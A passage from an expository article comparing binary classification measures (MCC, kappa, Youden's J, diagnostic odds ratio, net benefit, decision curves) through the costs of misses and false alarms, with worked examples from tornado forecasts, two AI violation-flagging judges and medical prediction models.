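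This breaks the third of three axioms that Piérard, Halin and colleagues (2024) propose in *Foundations of the Theory of Performance-Based Ranking* for ranking anything by its performance. The first is that adding or removing a competitor must not change the order of the others. The second is that a classifier whose results are certain to be no more satisfactory than another's must not rank above it. The third, as *The Tile* (2024) explains it, is that mixing classifiers or adding noise to them must not give a result that is certainly better than the best classifier or worse than the worst. Tossing a coin between the two classifiers above gives an MCC worse than either. The DOR also breaks this axiom, since it drops from infinity to 9.

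Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity, PPV and F1 all satisfy these axioms. According to *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026), balanced accuracy and kappa also give valid rankings if every classifier faces the same prevalence. Accuracy satisfies the axioms but fails Gösgens and colleagues' most important test, while the MCC does the reverse. Sensitivity satisfies the axioms even though a classifier that always answers yes gets a perfect score on it. People have to agree on which list of properties to use before they can use it to choose a measure.

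Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, criticize the MCC by examining the classifier that results from choosing the threshold that maximizes it. They simulated 100,000 cases in two normally distributed groups, fitted a logistic regression, and repeated this with fewer and fewer positives.

| Prevalence | Cut-off with the highest MCC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
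|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.426 | 76.7% | 89.9% |
| 10% | 0.358 | 57.9% | 96.4% |
| 5% | 0.267 | 51.3% | 97.6% |
| 1% | 0.166 | 31.5% | 99.4% |

The two groups are equally far apart throughout, but at a prevalence of 1% the chosen classifier misses two thirds of the positives. Holzmann and Klar conclude that the MCC, kappa and F1 are not robust to class imbalance. Kappa is less robust than the MCC because, as positives become rarer, the likelihood ratio a case needs before the best classifier flags it grows without limit for kappa but levels off for the MCC.

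It is less clear whether this is a fault. In the same simulation, the threshold with the highest J would give a sensitivity and specificity of about 84% at every prevalence. At 1%, that means roughly 840 hits and 15,700 false alarms, compared with 315 hits and 600 false alarms for the threshold with the highest MCC. Many users would prefer the second result. Holzmann and Klar themselves doubt that a threshold should ignore prevalence as completely as J's does. They propose adding a constant to the MCC's denominator, which moves the measure towards J as the constant grows. With the constant at 0.1, sensitivity at 1% prevalence is 70.4%. However, the user has to choose the constant, and the resulting threshold depends largely on that choice.

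Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024), in *Mind your prevalence!*, raise a related problem in validating models that predict a chemical compound's properties from its structure. They point out that the MCC may be too low when positives are very common or extremely rare. One fix is to calculate the MCC as if half of the cases were positive, which raises Finley's MCC from 0.377 to 0.58. But that removes the guarantee about PPV and NPV at the real prevalence, which was the main reason for preferring the MCC to J.

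### Can kappa rise as a classifier gets worse?

Delgado and Tibau think researchers should stop using kappa to compare classifiers and use the MCC instead. Their main evidence is a set of constructed tables in which a classifier keeps making more errors while its kappa goes up. The simplest has one hit, one false alarm, one true negative and a growing number of misses:

| Misses | Sensitivity | Share of cases that are positive | MCC | Kappa |
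|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 71% | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| 10 | 9% | 85% | −0.41 | −0.14 |
| 100 | 1% | 98% | −0.49 | −0.02 |

As the number of misses increases, the MCC falls steadily towards −0.5. Kappa falls until there are about four misses and then rises back towards 0, so the classifier with 100 misses scores higher on kappa than the one with four. Delgado and Tibau call this contrary to common sense.

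The anomaly does occur, but only where kappa is negative. The analysis covers three families of two-class tables, each with a fixed number of hits and true negatives per false alarm and a growing number of misses. In the first family, there are *a* hits and *a* true negatives per false alarm. Kappa reaches zero at *a*² misses per false alarm and its lowest point at *a*² + (*a* + 1)√(*a*² + 1), which is always larger. In the second, there are *a* hits and one true negative per false alarm. Kappa reaches zero at *a* misses per false alarm and its lowest point at *a* + (*a* + 1)√2. The third has no true negatives, and kappa is negative throughout.

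This holds for every two-class table, as the formula for kappa shows:

kappa = 2(TP × TN − FP × FN) / [(TP + FN)(FN + TN) + (TP + FP)(FP + TN)].

Adding a miss lowers kappa's numerator, or leaves it unchanged if there are no false alarms, and always raises the denominator, so a positive kappa must fall. The same is true of adding a false alarm. When the numerator is negative, a larger denominator moves kappa back towards zero, as happens in Delgado and Tibau's tables. Finley would have needed more than 1,042 misses, instead of 23, for his kappa to become negative.

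An added correct answer always raises kappa, whether kappa is positive or negative. Adding true negatives, for example, moves kappa up towards F1, which is never lower than kappa. Kappa therefore fails strong monotonicity only because an added error can raise it, and this happens only for classifiers that do worse than chance. A developer can make such a classifier better than chance by reversing its answers.

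The tables also don't show that a worse classifier can get a higher kappa on the same true labels, which was Delgado and Tibau's aim. Each extra miss in their families adds a positive case, so the share of positives rises from 50% to 98% in the table above. With fixed labels, a classifier gets worse by turning hits into misses or true negatives into false alarms. Kappa is monotone in the two-class case, so these changes always lower it, even when it is negative.

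Gösgens and colleagues found that with three or more classes, correcting an error can lower kappa. It can also lower the MCC, so this is no reason to switch from kappa to the MCC. In the three-class examples for which Delgado and Tibau give values, kappa is again negative wherever it moves in the wrong direction.

Their other results suggest that the two measures are closely related. Kappa equals the MCC when misses and false alarms are equally common. If there are no false alarms, kappa is 2m²/(1 + m²), where m is the MCC, so the two measures rank such classifiers in the same order and never differ by more than about 0.13.

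### How often the measures disagree

Gösgens and colleagues tested how much the choice of measure matters in practice, using a rain forecasting model from the Russian company Yandex. The model gives a probability of rain for periods from ten minutes to two hours ahead. They applied six thresholds to these probabilities to get six classifiers, then counted how often two measures ranked a pair of classifiers differently over 12 days.

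| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 96.5% | | |
| Kappa | 37.5% | 58.9% | |
| MCC | 44.3% | 52.0% | 6.7% |

Accuracy and balanced accuracy almost always disagreed, because accuracy was higher at strict thresholds and balanced accuracy was higher at lenient ones. This is close to a worst case, since the six classifiers differ only in how readily they predict rain, which the two measures weigh differently. If one model had been better than another at telling rain from dry weather, the measures would have agreed more often.

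The measures agreed much more on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images with classes of equal size. When Gösgens and colleagues compared ten leading models, the measures disagreed only from the fifth model down. The fifth and sixth had accuracies of 86.46% and 86.43%, a difference too small to matter much.

On film reviews sorted into five sentiment classes of unequal size, the order of seven systems changed more from one measure to another. FastText came fifth on accuracy, fourth on the MCC, and second on balanced accuracy and kappa. Balanced accuracy and kappa ranked all seven systems identically, although they had disagreed on most pairs of rain thresholds.

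Gösgens and colleagues also checked every possible set of labels for two to ten cases. With four or five cases, balanced accuracy, kappa and the MCC always ranked any two classifiers in the same order, while accuracy sometimes ranked them differently. With nine or ten cases, every pair of measures ranked at least some classifiers differently.

They take these results as support for their list, since measures with more of the properties tend to agree with one another. The rain data fit this pattern only partly. F1 lacks a constant baseline, class symmetry and strong monotonicity, yet it disagreed with kappa on only 3.3% of pairs. A more likely explanation is that dry periods were far more common than rain, and kappa approaches F1 as the number of true negatives grows.

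When neither classifier is clearly better, their ranking can depend on the measure, as it does for the two AI judges. Judge A has the higher J and DOR, while judge B has the higher accuracy and kappa. The MCC is 0.427 for A and 0.423 for B, and with 83 violations that difference is too small to separate them.

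## How the costs of misses and false alarms decide between the measures

The ranking of the two AI judges changes from one measure to the next because the measures give different relative weights to missed violations and false alarms. Anyone who can say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can compare the judges directly by the harm their errors do.

Let the cost ratio, r, be the number of false alarms that do as much harm as one miss. Counted in false alarms, the expected cost per case is

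expected cost = r × π × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity).

In terms of the four counts, this is (r × FN + FP)/n. Finley had 23 misses and 72 false alarms, so his total cost is 23r + 72. The total is 51r for never forecasting a tornado and 2,752 for always forecasting one. If a missed tornado is as bad as ten false alarms, the totals are 302, 510 and 2,752, so Finley's is the lowest.

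Correct predictions can also cause harm, since people who shelter from a real tornado still lose an afternoon. Smits includes these harms in the formula, but they need no separate terms if the harm of a miss means how much worse it is to miss a positive than to catch it, and the harm of a false alarm means how much worse it is to flag a negative than to leave it alone.

### The cost ratio behind each measure

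With r = 1, the expected cost is the error rate, so choosing by accuracy amounts to treating a missed tornado as no worse than a false alarm. Setting r to (1 − π)/π gives

expected cost = (1 − π)(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − π)(1 − specificity) = (1 − π)(1 − J).

At that ratio, the classifier with the highest J has the lowest cost. For Finley's forecasts the ratio is 2,752/51, or about 54, so ranking tornado forecasters by J in effect treats one missed tornado as being as bad as about 54 false alarms.

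Youden described his index, J, as treating the two errors as equally undesirable, which Smits shows is true only when half of the population is ill. If a quarter are ill, J counts a miss as much as three false alarms, and if three quarters are ill, the weights are reversed. Lung cancer is more common in men than in women, so J gives a missed cancer less weight in men, and Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist who thinks that way. In Finley's tornado forecasts, J counts a miss as much as 54 false alarms. If tornadoes had been ten times as common, that number would have dropped to 4.5, though each tornado would have been just as destructive.

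Smits objects to using J by default but does see settings where the shifting ratio makes sense. When a health service screens for a rare disease, a positive result often leads only to a visit to the doctor, so false alarms do little harm. Where most of the people tested are ill, a positive result may lead straight to an invasive procedure.

The number of false alarms that offset one hit in kappa depends on the classifier. At Finley's values, flagging another group of cases raises kappa if more than about 19% of them are positive, so about 4.3 false alarms (81/19) offset each hit. This number also varies for the DOR. The table shows roughly how many avoided false alarms would improve each measure as much as one more hit.

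| | Finley | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Kappa | 4.3 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| DOR | 5.6 | 7.5 | 3.1 |
| J | 54 | 11 | 11 |

Under the DOR, a hit offsets more than twice as many false alarms for judge A as for judge B, although both judged the same responses. Smits objects to choosing thresholds by the DOR for a related reason. A high DOR can come from high sensitivity or high specificity, so the user doesn't know which one the threshold favors.

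### The diagnostic odds ratio as a range of costs

Finley's forecasts cost less than never warning when 23r + 72 is below 51r, which means r must be above 72/28, or 2.6. They cost less than always warning when 23r + 72 is below 2,752, so r must be below 2,680/23, or 116.5. In general, a classifier that does better than chance beats both constant answers when

FP/TP < r < TN/FN.

Dividing the upper limit by the lower one gives (TP × TN)/(FP × FN), which is the DOR. For Finley, the limits are 116.5 and 2.6, and dividing them before rounding gives 45.3.

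The limits are the odds against a tornado after each kind of forecast. After a warning, the odds were 72 to 28 against, so heeding a warning made sense only for people who would accept at least 2.6 false alarms to avoid one miss. After a forecast of no tornado, the odds were 2,680 to 23 against, so anyone who would accept more than 116.5 false alarms to avoid one miss should have taken shelter anyway.

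Within the range, the savings vary a great deal. This table compares Finley's total cost with that of the cheaper constant forecast:

| False alarms as bad as one miss | Cheaper constant forecast | Its cost | Finley's cost | Share saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never warn | 51 | 95 | −86% |
| 5 | never warn | 255 | 187 | 27% |
| 10 | never warn | 510 | 302 | 41% |
| 54 | either | 2,752 | 1,314 | 52% |
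| 100 | always warn | 2,752 | 2,372 | 14% |
| 200 | always warn | 2,752 | 4,672 | −70% |

The top row is Finley's baseline-adjusted accuracy, −0.86. A classifier's saving over a constant forecast is largest at the cost ratio where the two constant forecasts cost the same, and there it equals J. The DOR is the highest cost ratio at which the classifier saves anything divided by the lowest.

Users can't tell from the width alone whether their own cost ratio is inside the range. If tornadoes had been ten times as common and Finley's sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same, his range would have run from 0.21 to 9.7, with the same DOR. A forecaster with Finley's DOR but 87% sensitivity and specificity would have a range from about 8 to 363 at the actual prevalence. People who think a missed tornado is as bad as five false alarms should follow Finley and ignore the other forecaster. People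 who think it is as bad as 200 false alarms should do the opposite.

### Two judges, four false alarms

Here are the full results for the two judges of Collot and colleagues, next to those of a judge that never reports a violation:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Never flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations found (TP) | 63 | 47 | 0 |
| False alarms (FP) | 133 | 69 | 0 |
| Violations missed (FN) | 20 | 36 | 83 |
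| Acceptable responses passed (TN) | 784 | 848 | 917 |
| Accuracy | 0.847 | 0.895 | 0.917 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.807 | 0.746 | 0.5 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0 |
| DOR | 18.6 | 16.0 | undefined |

Judge A finds 16 more violations than judge B but raises 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra violation found. A is therefore the better judge only if missing a violation is worse than raising four false alarms.

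The measures disagree because they have different cost ratios. Accuracy has a ratio of 1 and kappa has one of about 3 here, and both rank B above A. Balanced accuracy has a ratio of 11 and ranks A above B. Collot and colleagues write that balanced accuracy "correctly identifies" A as superior, but in terms of costs, A is superior only for people whose own ratio is above 4.

If the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm is below about 1.5, it is best to flag nothing. B is best from 1.5 to 4, A is best from 4 to 39, and above 39 it is best to flag every response. A beats both flagging nothing and flagging everything between 2.1 and 39.2, and B does so between 1.5 and 23.6. The upper end of A's range is a slightly larger multiple of its lower end than B's is, which is why A's DOR is higher.

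The figure of four is uncertain because the test set has only 83 violations. If the judges' errors were independent, its 95% interval would run from about 2 to 15. The figure also depends on prevalence. If 2% of responses were violations instead of 8.3%, and both judges kept their error rates, A would raise almost 18 extra false alarms for each extra violation it found.

In the other pair of judges that Collot and colleagues compare, the one with the higher J finds 50 of the 200 violations among 1,000 responses and raises 20 false alarms, while the other finds 40 and raises none. The first judge raises two false alarms for each extra violation it finds, so it is better if a miss is worse than two false alarms. But both judges miss at least three quarters of the violations, and if a miss is more than 5.2 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging everything would be better than using either.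 The second judge is better than flagging everything or nothing at ratios between 0 and 5, and its DOR is infinite only because the lower limit is zero.

These calculations apply when a system acts on each flagged response, for example by blocking it or sending it to a human reviewer. Collot and colleagues, however, mainly want a judge for comparing models. They accept that a safety team may have other priorities, such as catching nearly every violation, and advise looking at the four counts as well as balanced accuracy.

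### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers usually express the cost ratio, r, as a threshold probability, t, the lowest risk at which a doctor or patient would choose to act. The formula is r = (1 − t)/t. According to *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would have a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not at a lower risk, considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. The ranking of judges A and B reverses at that same ratio, and 16 of A's 80 extra flags, also 20%, are hits.

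The net benefit of a classifier is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t).

Net benefit counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives, after converting them into true positives at a rate set by the threshold probability t. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare it to the profit of a wine importer who buys in euros and sells in dollars, and so must convert one currency before subtracting. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to finding seven ill people in every hundred tested, with no false alarms.

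Net benefit equals prevalence minus the expected cost divided by r, so at any ratio it ranks classifiers in the same order as expected cost. In the 1884 note that introduced J, Peirce also gave a formula for the average profit per prediction, and Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, trace net benefit back to it. Peirce multiplied the number of true positives by the gain from each, subtracted the number of false positives times the loss from each, and divided the result by the number of forecasts. Dividing this profit by the gain from one true positive gives net benefit. Murphy thinks Peirce's formula may have been the first mathematical treatment of the value of weather forecasts.

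A decision curve, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, plots net benefit against the threshold probability. It includes a line for treating everyone and a line for treating no one, which always has a net benefit of zero. For the two judges, the curve would pass through these points, in net violations found per 1,000 responses:

| Threshold | False alarms as bad as one miss | Judge A | Judge B | Flag everything |
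|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 60.3 | 45.6 | 64.3 |
| 5% | 19 | 56.0 | 43.4 | 34.7 |
| 10% | 9 | 48.2 | 39.3 | −18.9 |
| 20% | 4 | 29.8 | 29.8 | −146.3 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 6.0 | 17.4 | −310.0 |
| 50% | 1 | −70.0 | −22.0 | −834.0 |

A reader finds the row closest to their preference and picks the largest number in it, or flags nothing if every number is negative.

Vickers and colleagues argue that statistical significance shouldn't affect this choice. If records show that one bus route home takes 30 minutes on average and another takes 35, someone in a hurry should take the faster one even if the difference isn't significant. This is sound advice for a developer who has to pick a judge today. If the developer could label another thousand responses first, the wide interval around four is a reason to consider doing so. Vickers and colleagues accept that confidence intervals can help in deciding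 whether to collect more data.

Rousson and Zumbrunn use a decision curve to show how a threshold chosen to maximize J performs for users with other preferences. They predicted death from coronary heart disease within 30 years for 4,658 people, 30% of whom died of it. J was highest at a cut-off of 0.306, close to the prevalence. They then fixed that classification and calculated its net benefit for doctors with different thresholds. The net benefit fell quickly as the doctors' thresholds moved away from 0.306, and was soon lower than that of treating everyone or no one.

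### What the advocates of net benefit have found

Assel and Vickers (2025), in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*, compare four hypothetical tests for a cancer that 20% of patients have. They assume that doctors would do up to ten biopsies to find one cancer. This means a threshold of 10% and a cost ratio of 9. Accuracy, J, kappa and the DOR below follow from the sensitivities and specificities.

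| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | J | Kappa | DOR | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Specific" | 60% | 90% | 84% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.5 | 0.111 |
| "Sensitive" | 90% | 60% | 66% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 13.5 | 0.144 |
| "Highly sensitive" | 95% | 50% | 59% | 0.45 | 0.26 | 19 | 0.146 |
| "Extremely sensitive" | 99% | 47% | 57% | 0.46 | 0.26 | 88 | 0.151 |
| Biopsy everyone | 100% | 0% | 20% | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0.111 |

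The "specific" test has the highest accuracy, kappa and F1 score, but at these costs it is worth no more than doing a biopsy on everyone. The DOR ranks the "extremely sensitive" test first, as net benefit does, but they agree only because of the particular costs used here. When 9% of patients have the cancer, the "specific" test has the highest net benefit, while the DORs stay the same.

Assel and Vickers describe the ranking by net benefit as the one that fits clinical intuition. That intuition is the rule of ten biopsies per cancer, which they also put into the net benefit formula, so the agreement is not an independent test of net benefit. But the example does show that someone who accepts the rule can't safely choose by any of the other measures.

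Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give an example with real patients in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. The ADNEX model estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant, and doctors often recommend advanced surgery when this chance is at least 10%. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had malignant tumors, the model's estimates were too low on average. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the estimates to correct this, which left the model's ranking of the women unchanged. The counts after recalibration can be calculated from their rates.

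| At a threshold of 10% | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant tumors found | 414 | 427 |
| Benign tumors flagged | 164 | 269 |
| Accuracy | 0.794 | 0.691 |
| J | 0.597 | 0.399 |
| Kappa | 0.592 | 0.392 |
| DOR | 37.4 | 43.3 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

Recalibration made the probabilities more accurate, but accuracy, J and kappa all fell sharply. Almost half of the women had malignant tumors, so J's cost ratio of a miss to a false alarm was 1.06, about the same as accuracy's, whereas a 10% threshold implies a ratio of 9. At a ratio of 9, the recalibrated model is slightly better, because it detects 13 more malignant tumors and leads to 105 more unnecessary operations, or about eight for each additional tumor. The gain is too small to justify recalibration at this threshold, but a researcher who relied on accuracy or J would have kept the miscalibrated estimates.

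Van Calster and colleagues checked 32 measures and found that accuracy, balanced accuracy, J, kappa, the DOR, F1 and the MCC are improper at the thresholds doctors normally use, which means that a model with wrong probabilities can score better on average than one with the correct ones. They advise against all seven and recommend the area under the ROC curve, a plot of predicted against observed risk, a plot of the predicted risks in each group, and a measure of usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps these recommendations.

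Their objection concerns models that produce probabilities, which a researcher can distort to raise an improper score. Finley's forecasts and the two judges' verdicts contain no probabilities, but the cost argument still applies to them. So does Van Calster and colleagues' point that the rarity of a disease and the cost ratio don't determine each other, because rarity is a fact about the population and the cost ratio comes from the decision. J ties the cost ratio to rarity by giving a miss more weight the rarer the disease is.

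Machine learning researchers seldom choose measures by the costs of misses and false alarms. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. At the two conferences that were not about health, more than half of the papers that evaluated binary classifiers reported accuracy. Flores and colleagues think the costs of the two errors are rarely similar enough to justify using it.

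### When the costs are unknown or disputed

The usual objection to choosing a measure by the costs of errors is that nobody knows those costs. According to Murphy, Clayton raised it in 1891, pointing out how hard it was to put a dollar figure on failing to anticipate the weather. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper on radiotherapy for breast cancer that itself uses net benefit, describes the profit and loss as unknown in most applications.

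Kelly, Dunstan and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating cutpoints for the MHI-5 and MCS using the GHQ-12*, compared cut-offs for a five-question test for anxiety and depression. They used answers from 14,669 people in Britain, 25.3% of whom were cases according to a longer questionnaire. The five-question test counts people with low scores as cases. J was highest at a cut-off of 76 points, and the error rate was lowest at 60. For every 1,000 people, the cut-off of 76 finds 191 cases and raises 171 false alarms, while the cut-off of 60 finds 120 and raises 43. The higher cut-off is therefore better if a missed case is worse than about 1.8 false alarms. Kelly and colleagues found it difficult to compare the consequences of the two errors and recommended J, partly because its cut-off hardly changes with prevalence. That is useful in a survey that compares countries and doesn't decide who is treated.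 A clinic that used the same cut-off would be accepting J's assumption that, at this prevalence, a missed case is about three times as bad as a false alarm.

Vickers and colleagues answer that a doctor who can't name a threshold can't use a prediction at all. A predicted risk of 40%, for example, doesn't help a doctor decide on a biopsy unless the doctor knows whether 40% is high enough to do one. This is a good answer to doctors, but less so to a developer who publishes a classifier for strangers to use, because the developer makes no decisions about patients and may never learn who does.

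A rough idea of the costs is often enough, as Smits points out. To choose between judges A and B, a safety team only has to decide whether a missed violation is worse than four false alarms, which many teams could do at once. The choice is harder when users disagree. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries gave thresholds for advanced ovarian surgery ranging from 5% to 40%, so some would accept 19 unnecessary operations to avoid one miss and others only 1.5. If users of the two judges disagreed as much, some would be better off with A and others with B.

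When people disagree about the costs, some researchers average over a range of thresholds. The Brier score is twice the expected cost averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, when the costs of a miss and a false alarm add up to one. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, argue that it can rank tests wrongly for clinical use. Half of its thresholds are above 50%, where a false alarm is worse than a miss. Flores and colleagues respond by averaging only over the thresholds that experts consider plausible. *The continuous net benefit* proposes a weighted average of a rescaled net benefit for populations in which the best threshold varies from person to person.

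Flores and colleagues show that restricting the average to a range of thresholds can change which model scores best. Doctors disagree about whether the risk threshold for offering tamoxifen, a drug that helps prevent breast cancer, should be 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues adjusted one model to work well around 2%. Its Brier score over all thresholds was much worse than that of three other models, 0.0415 against 0.0263, but its score between 1.66% and 3% was the best.

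An average still depends on how much weight each threshold gets, so choosing the weights is an implicit choice of cost ratio. Flores and colleagues offer two versions, one that spreads the weight evenly over the thresholds and one that spreads it evenly over their log odds. For judges A and B, with the clinicians' range of 5% to 40% and the two costs again adding up to one, the first version gives average costs per 1,000 responses of 45.4 for A and 43.4 for B, so B is better. The second gives 40.5 for A and 42.0 for B, so A is better.

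The cost ratio doesn't matter when a fixed budget decides how many cases to flag. Flores and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of problem, with intensive-care beds as their example. If two classifiers flag the same number of cases, the one with more hits also has fewer false alarms and fewer misses. It is therefore better at any cost ratio, and accuracy, J, kappa and the DOR all rank it first. Suppose a safety team has time to review 116 of every 1,000 responses. Judge B flags 116, of which 47 are violations. Judge A flags 196, so the team would have to review a random 116 of those and would find about 37 violations. With time for 196 reviews, the team would find 63 violations using judge A, but only about 50 if it used judge B and reviewed 80 unflagged responses chosen at random.
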